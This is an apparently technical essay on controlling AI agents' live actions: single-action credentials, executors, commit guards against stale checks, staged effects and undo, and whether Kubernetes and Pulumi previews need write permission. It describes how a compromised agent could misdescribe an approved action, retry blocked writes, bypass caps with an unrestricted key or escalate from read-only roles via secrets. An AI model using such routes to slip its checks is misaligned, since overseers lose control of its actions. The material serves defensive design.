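An apply role or a borrowed permission allows everything in its scope while it lasts. An agent given one to restart a server might also be able to delete another server. Several recent designs reduce this risk by issuing a short-lived credential for a single approved action. An executor, a separate program that holds the live credential, then carries out the action.

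*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) contrasts its proposed design with role-based permissions. Under a role, the system checks whether an agent has permission to shut down servers in general. In the proposed design, the agent's identity gives it no authority. The approval of one recorded decision creates a credential that lists the type of action, the resources and the time limits, and the agent can't transfer it to anyone else.

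*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes the checks in more detail. Its token specifies one agent, one action, one resource, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. Before each action, a gateway between the agent and the target system checks the signature, compares the request with the token, and confirms that the token has calls left and hasn't been revoked.

Unlike the first design, *AGENTCAP* lets an agent delegate its authority to another agent through a new token. This token must cover the same action and resource as the original, can't allow more calls or last longer, and must permit fewer further delegations. A chain of agents therefore can't gain authority, and it has a maximum length.

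A token that names only the action and the resource might still let the agent choose the amount of a refund. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) prevents this by requiring the request to match every detail the user approved. The user can leave a detail open within a limit, such as any amount up to $50. The approval also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

The same paper assumes that the agent controls everything on its own machine, including any stored credentials and the chat with the user. If the user approved actions by typing "yes" in that chat, a compromised agent could describe a $50 refund and request a $5,000 one. The gateway therefore runs on a separate machine, and trusted software creates the approval screen from the request itself. The agent can add an explanation only in an area labeled untrusted. The approval covers exactly what the screen shows, which ties the credential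 to an accurate preview.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies similar rules to refunds and payments. The language model never receives the credentials for these actions and can only propose them. The executor accepts a proposal only if it comes with a signed token. The token contains a hash of the action, which is a short code that changes if any detail of the action does.

In the refund example, such a system could work like this:

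1. The agent reads the shop's payments with a read-only key and submits a list of 40 refunds.
2. The executor computes a hash of the list and shows the reviewer the count, the total and each refund.
3. The reviewer approves, and the approval system issues a token that contains the hash and expires in ten minutes.
4. The executor computes the hash again. If it matches the token, the executor issues the refunds with its own live key.

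If the agent reruns its filter after the approval and submits 4,000 refunds, the hash no longer matches and the executor rejects them. But the executor would issue all 4,000 if they were already on the list the reviewer approved, because the hash would match.

GitHub's agents propose changes and a separate job carries them out, so that job is an executor too. Its default limits are low for most operations, according to GitHub's documentation. For example, a run can open one issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs), add one comment and close ten pull requests (proposed code changes).

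Keeping all secrets from an agent takes extra work. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and other tools from the machine it runs on, and some of the files there may contain keys. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness. It lets the agent read the machine's files but not change them, and hides selected locations behind empty folders. The agent's requests to its language model also need a key, which GitHub keeps in a separate program that forwards those requests.

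Stripe can act as the executor for a shop. When a request made with an agent-tagged key needs approval, Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and sends the request to a reviewer. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, once the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action itself, so the agent doesn't have to send the request again. If nobody approves the request within 14 days, it expires. The shop's 4,000 faulty refunds would create 4,000 approval requests, which should alert a reviewer who expects 40.

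The shop can change or delete the default approval rules. If it required approval only for refunds above $100, for example, all 4,000 refunds of $50 would go through without review. A condition on the number of requests in a given period would catch them.

### What separation is worth in the refund example

A simple formula gives the average loss per live run from wrong refunds:

```
expected loss = e × D × (n × q + m)
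```

The inputs are illustrative, not measurements:

- *e* = 0.02 is the chance that a proposal is wrong.
- *D* = $198,000 is the damage if a wrong proposal takes effect, from 3,960 wrong refunds of $50.
- *n* = 50 is the number of dry runs for each live run.
- *q* = 0.01 is the chance that a dry run executes live by mistake.
- *m* = 0.2 is the chance that the review before a live run misses an error.

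Without review, the average damage per proposal would be *e* × *D*, or $3,960. With 50 dry runs per live run and a 1% chance that each dry run executes live by accident, an average of 0.5 dry runs take effect unreviewed for every live run, which adds $1,980 in expected damage. The review of the live run misses one error in five, which adds another $792. The expected loss per live run is therefore $2,772.

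A separate credential prevents dry runs from executing live, so *q* becomes 0 and the expected loss falls to $792. The remaining loss comes entirely from errors that the reviewer misses. A cap of 100 refunds per run limits the damage from each run to $5,000. With both safeguards, the expected loss is $20.

| Protection | Calculation | Expected loss per live run |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 0.02 × $198,000 × (0.5 + 0.2) | $2,772 |
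| Separate credential | 0.02 × $198,000 × 0.2 | $792 |
| Flag and cap of 100 refunds | 0.02 × $5,000 × (0.5 + 0.2) | $70 |
| Separate credential and cap | 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.2 | $20 |

In this example, the cap alone reduces the loss more than the separate credential alone, because the damage comes from the number of refunds. A cap would do little against a single action that destroys a database. And if the cap is in the shop's executor but the agent has its own unrestricted live key, the agent can bypass the cap by sending refunds straight to Stripe.

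Stripe's rules could enforce the cap by blocking refunds above a set number in a given period. However, Stripe allows only one active rule for each action. A shop that wants both a reviewer's approval for every refund and a firm cap would probably have to build one of them into its own software.

The formula assumes that every proposal has the same chance of being wrong, that nobody stops an accidental live run partway, and that the shop recovers none of the money. An agent may correct its mistakes over 50 dry runs, so the early proposals are more likely to be wrong than the final one. In that case, the formula understates the benefit of separation. It overstates the benefit if the same faulty filter would run live more than once, because it counts the full damage each time, although the shop can't refund the same payments in full twice. It also assumes that separation works perfectly, which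 a wildcard in a trust policy or a stray live key would prevent.

The value of a separate credential depends heavily on how often dry runs execute live (*q*). A separate credential without a cap saves about $1,980 per live run if one dry run in 100 executes live, but only about $20 if one in 10,000 does. A company whose dry runs almost never execute live would gain more from better review or a cap.

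The quality of the review matters too. The paid testers in Anthropic's study approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the shop's reviewers missed errors that often, the expected loss with a separate credential and no cap would be about $3,400, compared with $2,772 for a flag alone with reviewers who miss one error in five.

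## The case for checking and undoing actions at execution time

A preview shows the system's state at the time of the dry run. Before the live run, another person or program may have changed a condition that the action's safety depended on. On a third view, the protection therefore belongs at the commit, where software can check the current state, and after it, where people can undo a mistake.

People who hold this view also expect some mistakes to get past every earlier check. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly calls repairing the damage from an agent's mistake a safety requirement because some agents can do so much harm.

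### The gap between check and use

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that promotes a snapshot, which means making a saved copy of some data the one that other programs use. It can go wrong like this:

1. The agent reads the snapshot's record, which is at version 17. The snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, and company policy allows the promotion.
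2. The agent decides to promote the snapshot and starts writing the request.
3. Another program validates the snapshot again, and this time it fails. The program records the failure, which raises the record to version 18.
4. The agent's request arrives. The agent has permission and the request is valid, so the database promotes a snapshot that has failed validation.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because the result depends on whether the change or the agent's request arrives first. An accurate preview would not have helped, because the snapshot was fine in step 1. A separate live credential would not have helped either, because it allows the promotion whatever has happened to the snapshot since.

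The gap is much longer for agents than for ordinary programs. A database transaction usually takes milliseconds. An agent's task takes seconds to minutes, most of which the language model spends generating text (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, *CoAgent*, 2026). Waiting for a person's approval can add days.

An agent's confidence does not reliably indicate whether something has changed. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested placed their confidence in the highest of ten bands for 87% of their proposals, and these ratings separated safe proposals from unsafe ones little better than chance.

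One remedy is to read the record again just before writing. This shortens the gap, but the record can still change between the second read and the write. A commit guard closes the gap by making the check part of the write. In simplified form, the database command for the snapshot might look like this:

```
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 42
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false
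  AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK'
```

The database tests the conditions and makes the change in one step. If the snapshot has failed validation in the meantime, no record matches and nothing changes.

### Three commit guards

Zheng and colleagues compare three guards that differ only in what they test at the commit:

- An any-change guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent read it.
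- A version guard blocks the action if the record that the agent read has a new version number.
- A condition guard blocks the action only if one of the conditions that make it safe no longer holds. The command above is an example.

For the snapshot, they give these results:

| Change after the agent's read | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
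| An audit program updates its own field in the record | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring program writes a note elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. The any-change and version guards are easier to build because nobody has to work out in advance which changes matter, but they also stop safe actions.

Terraform rejects a saved plan as stale if its own record of the infrastructure has changed at all since the plan was made. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* explains that a plan can become stale without any meaningful change. For example, `terraform import` can alter the record without altering the infrastructure.

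A plan can become stale because of its own live run. In another thread, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user got the error when trying to reread a plan that Terraform was still applying. The error remained after the run failed, so the user would have needed a new plan to finish the job. HashiCorp says HCP Terraform discards a saved plan if another run changes the record first.

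Rejecting a plan creates little work beyond making and reviewing a new one. But Terraform's record doesn't include changes that people make by hand, so the check can reject a plan because of a harmless import and accept one after somebody has manually altered a server.

### The ShiftGuard study

Zheng and colleagues built the ShiftGuard benchmark to measure how often each guard makes either kind of mistake. It covers sixteen operations on jobs, data, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role.

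Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, wrote 3,456 proposals for these operations. The researchers saved each proposal and replayed it under every guard, so any difference in results between guards came from the guards, not the models.

They also ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In the main test, a script supplied the correct action each time, and a second program changed the data between the check and the write. Each operation faced eleven conditions: one with no interference, five in which a change made the action unsafe, and five in which a change was harmless. They ran each combination of operation and condition 20 times, for a total of 3,520 trials per guard.

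| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Second read, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column counts every trial that ended in a valid state, including those in which the other program had already done the job.

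The researchers made the write unsafe in five of the eleven conditions, and the unguarded write went ahead in all five. The resulting 45.5% therefore depends on the mix of tests and doesn't estimate how often unguarded agents cause harm. The 80% also depends on that mix, because four of the five harmless conditions raised the record's version number. A version guard would work much better in a system where most harmless changes happen in other records.

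The condition guard was also cheap. Its median time was 0.19 milliseconds, about the same as a write with no check at all.

### When the model supplies the version number

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. In the simplest design, the agent includes that number in its request. When the researchers replayed the models' proposals using this design, 4.9% of the proposals led to unsafe writes.

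All of these came from Phi-4-mini, which in 43.7% of its proposals gave a different version number from the one it had read. For example, it might read version 17 but write 18 in the request. If a failed validation then raises the record to version 18, the two numbers match and the guard allows the promotion.

The solution is to keep the version number away from the model. When the runtime (the software that runs the agent) stored the version from its own read, no unsafe write got through in the same replay.

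### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition guard's perfect score applies only to the conditions that the researchers had listed. They also tried five hazards that were not on the list:

- Another job starts using a file just before the agent deletes it.
- The approval for a new role expires before the agent grants the role.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot before the agent promotes an older one.
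- Another program starts replacing a credential before the agent replaces it too.
- A shared quota runs out before the agent adds workers to a job.

The condition guard allowed all five hazards in every trial. The other two guards don't depend on anyone foreseeing the problem, so they blocked the three hazards that altered the record itself. They missed the newly used file and the exhausted quota, which involved other tables in the database. Even the any-change guard missed these two, because its counter did not cover those tables.

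The researchers then tried to fix the file deletion by adding a condition that no job may be using the file. This worked when the other job had already saved its reference to the file. When the job was still saving it, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because the database checked an older view of the data.

The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock before they started. This increased the median deletion time trivially, from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. But every program that can add a reference must take the lock, and a team may not control all of them.

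A permission check in another system has a similar weakness, because a credential that is valid during the check can be invalid by the time the action runs. When the agent's software checked permission and then wrote to the database, 9.1% of the forced trials ended in an unsafe write because someone had revoked the permission in between.

Leaving a known condition off the list also lets unsafe writes through. In the replay of the models' proposals, a condition guard without the policy check allowed unsafe writes in 8.0% of cases, and one without the check for actions that had already happened allowed them in 4.0%.

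### What happens after a block

A blocked agent may simply try again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 1,839 blocks in which the action had become unsafe and no retry would have been right. The agents received one of four messages:

| Message to the agent | Share of blocks after which it tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
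| A safety condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

Retries are a particular problem for version guards. If an agent's request fails and the agent rereads the snapshot, it can repeat the same request with the right version number, and the guard will let it through. The guard ensures only that the agent had access to the latest information, which the agent may still ignore. A condition guard would block the second attempt too.

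### How far the results generalise

The models' small size matters less than it might seem, because a better model would still receive an outdated record. Without a guard, almost every model that never declined to act made unsafe proposals 41.7% of the time, and Gemma4-31B did no better than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B.

The 4.9% leak, by contrast, depends heavily on the model. Gemma4-31B leaked only 0.1%, and today's leading models would probably copy a version number more reliably than Phi-4-mini. But the runtime can store the number, so there is little reason to rely on the model to copy it.

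The scripted races are a bigger limitation. In a further test, other programs made changes at random times while the agent paused for a fraction of a second. With sixteen programs each making about 20 changes a second, most of them harmful, 66% of unguarded writes were unsafe. With one program and a pause of 0.05 seconds, about 1% or less were unsafe.

Reading a second time before writing was useless in the forced test, but in this one it let through at most 0.2%. The gap between that read and the write is less than a millisecond, so few changes fall within it. A team that can't build a commit guard, for instance because a supplier's service doesn't support one, can therefore still remove most of the risk by checking again just before writing.

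The strict guards also led agents to complete fewer tasks safely in busy systems. With sixteen programs making mostly harmless changes, agents completed 77.8% of tasks safely under the condition guard, 33.5% under the version guard and 3.5% under the any-change guard.

The same team wrote the guards, the tasks and the program that judged the results. The condition guard's zero therefore means that it reliably enforces a correct list of conditions, but it doesn't measure how complete a company's own list is. The five escaped hazards don't measure that either, because the researchers chose them to fall outside the list.

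### Holding changes back or reversing them

A guard can't catch a condition that nobody listed, so supporters of execution-time checks also want a way to undo the result. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for agents, argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than the command that produces it, just as it is easier to judge a cake by tasting it than by reading its recipe. The paper accepts that checking the process may be better for other work, such as an audit report.

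GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can hold the transaction open until the user accepts the result, and cancel it if the user refuses. The database guarantees this kind of undo, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, GoEX can make the change immediately and have the language model write a command that reverses it. This keeps the database available, but the reversing command may be wrong, so GoEX first tests both the change and the reversing command on a small imitation database.

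GoEX keeps a table of actions on outside services and the calls that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, the model proposes a reversal and GoEX records whether it worked, so the model should get that action's reversal wrong at most once. Developers who can't accept even one failure can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions in it.

Later systems develop one or the other of these approaches. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes the aim in database terms. The system makes a task's effects visible only after validating them, and otherwise rolls them back or compensates for them with a new action that offsets the old one, such as sending a correction.

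#### Cordon: staged effects

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back both changes to files and messages to the outside world. Suppose an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the staff chat. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon handles the task in three stages:

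1. **Prepare.** The agent's file changes go into a separate copy, which the agent can read as if they were real. Its message goes into an outbox and stays there.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole task together, including which earlier results went into the message.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the message. If not, it discards both.

The researchers tested this on 45 workflows that each contained a risky action, such as deleting many files or sending out a secret. An agent without protection completed all 45 risky actions. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is little evidence that it would stop risks they didn't think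 of.

The rollback test is more independent of those rules. In 15 trials, Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could always continue. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences and never passed the same test. Git didn't remove new files it wasn't tracking. With an added command to delete them, 12 of 15 trials passed, and the other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

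#### CoAgent: prepare, execute and reverse

Some work can't wait in a separate copy. An agent that repairs a live Kubernetes cluster has to see what a change does before it can choose the next one. Lyu and colleagues therefore let changes take effect at once and require every tool to come with its own undo. Each tool has three parts:

1. **Prepare** saves whatever the undo will need. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the structure and all the rows.
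2. **Execute** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** restores the earlier state from the saved information.

The order matters because the deletion destroys the information needed to undo it. In one experiment, a separate agent built cluster management tools as they were needed, and all 12 tools that made changes had a working reverse step.

CoAgent also addresses mistakes that no check on a single record would catch. In one of its tests, an agent has to repair services that run a faulty version of some software. After it lists the services, but just before it repairs them, a second agent reads the faulty version from one of them and creates a test copy that uses it. The first agent doesn't repair the copy because it wasn't on the list. Both agents report success, but the copy still has the faulty software.

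A version guard on the records being changed would have allowed every write, because none of those records had changed since the agents read them. The information became outdated only after the second agent's commit. CoAgent tracks what each agent has read, notifies the second agent when the repair happens, and lets it correct the copy with one command.

The usual database remedy is to cancel the second agent's work and start again, which can discard minutes of language-model output. Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks, cancelling and retrying was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (units of model text). CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running them in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of its 100 trials, however, the agent notified of a change misjudged whether it mattered. The trials used an inexpensive model, and the researchers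 expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes.

#### NaSh: undo long after the change

People may not notice a mistake for days. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command line that takes requests in ordinary language and keeps the old version of every file it changes. The new version takes effect immediately, so other programs can use it, whereas YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. With NaSh, a user can keep working and undo one command much later, as long as there is disk space for the old versions.

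Undoing a command late can cause new damage. If one command installs a program and a later command installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first command breaks the second program. NaSh could warn the user when a later command has altered the same file, but this kind of dependency is much harder to detect.

Gyawali and colleagues suggest that suppliers of outside services provide an undo for each operation and state its limits in every reply. If a service allows an undo for an hour but relies on another that allows only ten minutes, its reply would give the ten-minute limit. An agent's software could then read from the reply how long people have to notice a mistake, but only if suppliers build this feature.

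### Payments and sent email

Some actions can't be undone. A recipient may read an email within seconds and act on it, and a later correction doesn't change that. Other actions can be only partly undone. Gyawali and colleagues note that a cloud company may let a customer cancel an action but still charge for it. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows the warning "There is no undo" in the confirmation prompt that appears before Terraform destroys everything it manages.

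Patil and colleagues, who hold this view, would limit the damage through permissions. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to their bank account. Gyawali and colleagues, who also hold this view, would have the system ask the user before any call to an outside service, and combine the questions where possible.

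In Chen and colleagues' design, Cordon keeps emails and payments in an outbox until the whole task has passed validation. Once it has sent them, it can only record what happened and help people compensate for it. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an email or payment unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed, which reduces the risk of paying twice.

Lyu and colleagues mark tools whose effects cannot be undone as unrecoverable. CoAgent does not run these tools until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished. This prevents a payment based on another agent's unfinished work, but not a payment of the wrong amount.

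Irreversible actions therefore still depend on asking the user and limiting access. Asking the user is only as useful as the preview they see, and limiting access depends on credentials. But if software could check or undo the other actions, people would have far fewer to review, which matters because Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

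In the refund example, how much a commit guard helps depends on what it checks. If it checks only that the shop hasn't already refunded a payment, all 4,000 refunds pass. If it also checks that the payment repeats an earlier one by the same customer, it blocks the 3,960 wrong refunds and allows the 40 right ones. The agent left this second condition out of its filter and may leave it out of the guard too, so someone else has to write the guard.

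An outbox would help even without that condition. Suppose the agent issues one refund per second and an employee notices the mistake after ten minutes. Without an outbox, 600 refunds worth $30,000 have already gone out. If the shop's software holds every refund for an hour, none have gone out, and the employee can cancel the whole batch. However, the 40 customers who are owed money wait an hour longer, and all 4,000 refunds still go out if nobody checks the outbox in that time.

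## Whether an accurate preview needs permission to make the change

Getting an accurate preview can conflict with keeping the live credential away from the agent. The most accurate dry runs go through the live system's own checks, and some systems run those checks only for a caller who has permission to make the change. On those systems, an agent without that permission gets a less thorough preview or an error, but granting it removes the protection of a separate credential.

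### One permission for both modes in Kubernetes

Suppose an agent's only job is to preview changes to a shop's web application, which runs on Kubernetes. To send a dry-run patch, the agent needs a role with this rule:

```
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

A deployment is the object that describes an application and the number of copies to run. The rule has no field for dry runs, so it allows both of these requests:

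```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/web?dryRun=All
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/web
```

A dry run returns a preview of the change that a live run would make to the application. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, authorization for dry-run and live requests "is identical".

The current version of Kubernetes' *Authorization*, last updated in April 2026, is consistent with this. The server checks a caller's permission using only a fixed list of details, such as the user, the verb (here, patch), the resource and the namespace (a section of the cluster). The list doesn't include the dry-run parameter, so this check can't distinguish a dry run from a live run.

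According to the same page, permission to create or edit running programs in a namespace may also let someone start one that reads the secrets there or acts under a more powerful account. An agent given this permission only for previews could do the same by leaving out the dry-run parameter.

### How Pulumi's previews came to need write access

Pulumi, like Terraform, changes infrastructure to match a configuration. In 2022, a team was running `pulumi preview` with a role that could read everything in its Kubernetes cluster but change nothing. Then the previews began to fail, according to the team's report in *"pulumi preview" needs 'patch' permission when SSA is enabled*, Lightrun's copy of the GitHub discussion.

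The cause was version 3.22.0 of Pulumi's Kubernetes plugin, which turned on server-side apply by default. The Kubernetes server then merges the new settings with the existing ones, so an accurate preview needs a dry-run patch. Kubernetes rejected the patch because the role had no patch permission. The team had deliberately stayed on an older version, but another Pulumi package loaded the new version and ignored the setting that turned the feature off.

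The refused patch was to an object called `aws-auth`, which determines what access AWS roles have to the cluster. If the team had solved the problem by giving the preview role permission to patch that object, the role could have made itself an administrator.

A Pulumi maintainer, lblackstone, concluded that getting an accurate preview from the Kubernetes API requires patch permission. Other users had asked Kubernetes for a way to treat previews separately, but those discussions had apparently produced no result. The maintainer suggested either computing the preview without the server or using an admission controller to block live changes, but saw significant drawbacks in both.

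Pulumi soon turned the feature off by default again, in version 3.22.1, according to a user's comment on another page copied by Lightrun. It later made the preview fall back automatically to a local one when the server's dry run fails, according to the changelog on PyUp. Version 4 then turned server-side apply back on.

Pulumi's *Managing Resources with Server-Side Apply* says that previews work with restricted permissions because Pulumi computes them by comparing inputs, the settings that the user supplies. In *Documentation on SSA preview is incorrect*, rquitales (2024) replied that when Server-Side Apply is on, Pulumi always tries the server's dry run and compares inputs only if it lacks patch permission. The same command can therefore produce a more or less thorough preview depending on the credential, and a reviewer needs to know which one they are reading.

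The server's dry run can find real differences that the local preview misses, as it did with a networking tool's settings in one case on Lightrun. The advice there was to ignore the difference, but the user turned off server-side apply instead.

### Cognite and kubectl

Some tools require write access for a dry run even though it doesn't improve the preview. Cognite, which sells a data platform to industrial companies, has a deployment tool with a `--dry-run` option. A customer wanted to run it with a read-only credential on every proposed change and automatically post the output for the reviewer. The tool stopped with an error because the credential couldn't create or delete access groups. In the forum thread *deploy dry-run with read-only access* (2024), palronning replied for Cognite that the tool did expect full write and delete access, that this "shouldn't be necessary", and that a fix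 should be quick. Six months later, another customer reported the same problem in version 0.4.16.

A Kubernetes dry run needs patch permission because it goes through the same permission check as a live request. Cognite says its own tool required permissions that the preview didn't need. A team whose dry run fails with a permission error should find out whether the preview needs the missing permission before granting write access.

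Some teams want a preview without credentials. In *kubectl apply --dry-run=client attempts to connect to the server*, a user wanted to check proposed configuration changes before approval. For security, the machine that ran these checks had no cluster credentials, and a separate environment applied approved changes. The user expected `--dry-run=client` to work offline, but kubectl prompted for connection details and failed. The maintainers replied that this was known behaviour. The option doesn't send the change to the server, but it still needs access to the cluster.

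A credential on that machine would be within reach of anyone whose proposed change can influence what the machine runs.

### What a read-only preview can't check

Read access is enough for a preview that compares what exists with what the user wants. Terraform's plan role works this way. But the comparison can't show how the target system will respond. AWS might still reject the change because the apply role lacks a permission or the account has reached a limit. An agent with a read-only Stripe key can list 40 payments to refund, but it can't submit the refunds to find out whether Stripe would accept them.

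Kubernetes offers a partial remedy for missing permissions with the command `kubectl auth can-i`, which reports whether a user may perform an action but doesn't attempt it. An administrator can also check another account, such as the one that will carry out the live run. The command only checks permission for a type of action and resource, so it doesn't show whether an admission controller would reject a particular object, for example one that specifies 30 copies when the limit is 20.

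The formula from the refund example helps to weigh a deeper preview against the permission it needs. A read-only preview removes the term *n* × *q*, which stands for dry runs that execute live by mistake. But the reviewer sees less and may miss a larger share of errors, *m′* instead of *m*. The read-only preview is safer as long as:

```
m′ < m + n × q
```

With the earlier figures, the limit is 0.2 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.7, so the read-only preview is safer unless it raises the share of errors the reviewer misses from 20% to more than 70%. If only one dry run in 10,000 executes live, the limit falls to 20.5%, and even a slightly worse preview does more harm than the write permission would.

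For the faulty refund filter, the team loses nothing by choosing read-only access, because a read-only key is enough to produce the list that shows the count of 4,000. The choice is harder when only the server can detect the likely mistakes.

### How read access can expose secrets

An agent that can only read may still be able to do damage. According to the Kubernetes documentation, permission to get, list or watch objects gives access to their full contents, so an agent that can list secrets can read the passwords and keys in them. The role in the Pulumi report had these permissions on every type of resource. If one of the secrets is a token for an account with write access, a "read-only" agent can use it to make live changes.

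A dry run can also expose secrets. Kubernetes returns the whole object as it would be after the change, so an agent that previews a small change to a secret receives the rest of the secret.

Some requests that look like reads can do more than read. In *KEP-5681*, a proposal to extend Kubernetes permissions, Käldström (2025) points out that the server may initially treat a request to run a command inside a container as a "get". A role that can "get" everything might therefore seem read-only but also allow commands. Since version 1.35, the server by default also requires "create" permission for such requests. At the time of the proposal, it did not yet require this permission for proxy requests, which forward traffic to programs and machines in the cluster.

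The usual precaution is to list the resources the preview needs and leave secrets off the list. The preview then can't show changes to secrets, such as a new database password, so someone has to check those changes separately.

### Ways to preview without giving the agent write access

The agent needs the result of an accurate dry run, but it doesn't have to hold the credential that produces it. Teams have several options:

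| Approach | Fidelity | Agent's power to make live changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only comparison | Misses the server's own checks | None, unless it can read a live credential | Lower accuracy |
| Trusted service that sends only dry runs | Same as the server's dry run | None, unless the service has a fault | Building and guarding the service |
| Gateway that forces the parameter | Same as the server's dry run | Any change for which the server ignores the parameter | Covering every kind of request |
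| Disposable copy of the system | Depends on how closely the copy matches | None, if the copy contains no live credentials | Running and refreshing the copy |
| Permissions that distinguish the modes | Same as the server's dry run | None while the policy is active | Keeping roles and policies consistent |

#### A trusted service

A separate program can hold the credential and run previews for the agent:

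1. The agent submits the object it would like to apply.
2. The service builds the request itself, always with `dryRun=All`, and sends it with its own credential.
3. The server runs its checks and returns the finished object.
4. The service removes any secrets and passes the result to the agent and the reviewer.

The service should accept only the object, because an agent that could write the whole request could choose the parameters too. It should also use the same account as the live run. Otherwise, the dry run tests the wrong permissions and might pass when the live run would fail.

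This is probably the best choice for a team that already has an executor for approved changes. The executor has the live credential anyway, so adding a preview function doesn't give the credential to another program. The remaining risk is that a fault in the service drops the parameter and turns an agent's draft into a live change.

#### A gateway that forces the parameter

A gateway can add `dryRun=All` to every agent request that would change something. The agent can keep using ordinary tools such as kubectl. The gateway must hold the credential itself, or the agent could contact the server directly.

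The protection then depends on the server honouring the parameter. Pelisse (2018), in *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers*, wanted Kubernetes to add the parameter early because an older server might accept a dry-run request and make the change. The OpenShift fault that deleted real images shows that this can happen on a newer server too. A gateway should therefore allow only request types the team has tested, and it has to block those with no dry-run mode, such as running a command inside a container.

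#### A disposable copy

A team can instead copy the system, let the agent make its changes there, and delete the copy afterwards. The agent needs write permission only on the copy. This can reveal problems that appear after the point where a Kubernetes dry run stops. For example, the copy would try to start 27 more instances of the web application and might run out of memory.

The copy costs money to run and becomes outdated as production changes. It is meant to keep the agent separate from production, but if the team also copies the cluster's secrets, the agent may find a payment key that still works on real accounts. The team has to replace such keys with test keys, and then the copy no longer behaves exactly like production.

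#### Permissions that distinguish the modes

Kubernetes roles can't allow only dry runs, but an admission controller can block live requests, because the server marks which requests are dry runs. A team can give the agent patch permission and add a policy that rejects the agent's patches unless they are dry runs. This is the second alternative that Pulumi's maintainer suggested.

Käldström describes the weaknesses of granting too much access in a role and then restricting it with a policy. The team has to coordinate two sets of rules and name the agent in both. It must activate the policy before granting the role, and remove the role before the policy, or the agent can make live changes while the role is in force without the policy. `kubectl auth can-i` also doesn't check the policy, so it would report that the agent may patch the application.

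If someone deletes the policy by mistake, the agent can make live changes, and nobody gets a warning because its previews keep working. Version 1.37 of Kubernetes makes accidental deletion less likely. Its release announcement describes a beta feature that loads policies from files on the server's disk (Kubernetes, 2026). The server enforces these policies as soon as it starts, and they can protect other policies from changes made through the API.

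Käldström's proposal, called conditional authorization, would replace the two sets of rules with one. At present, the component that checks permissions, the authorizer, can allow a request, deny it or leave the decision to another authorizer. Under the proposal, it could also return a condition. For the preview agent, this could work as follows:

1. The agent sends a patch. The authorizer sees the user, verb and resource, and answers that the agent may proceed only if the request is a dry run.
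2. The server merges the patch and lets admission controllers alter the result, as usual.
3. Before saving anything, the server tests the condition. A dry run passes and returns its preview. The server rejects a live patch.

This use is an inference from the design. A condition can test the request's options, which include the dry-run setting, but Käldström's list of example uses doesn't mention dry runs. The proposal also leaves support for conditions in Kubernetes' ordinary roles to later work, so at first a team would need an authorizer that supports conditions, such as an external service.

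Conditional authorization therefore doesn't yet change the basic rule. Käldström planned an early test version for Kubernetes 1.37, and a March 2026 draft of Kubernetes' *Authorization* describes the feature as off by default. The announcement of version 1.37, released on 26 August 2026, doesn't include it among the early test features it highlights. *Kubernetes 1.37* (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026) lists 19 changes that affect security and doesn't mention it either, so the feature may have missed the release. Until it arrives, a team that wants Kubernetes itself to separate the modes has to rely on an admission policy.

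## Where a dry run on the real system differs from the live run

A dry run can give misleading results even when it has every permission it needs, because it stops before the change and so leaves out whatever the change would trigger. Other people may also alter the system before the live run, a problem that commit guards address, but the differences described here arise even if nobody does.

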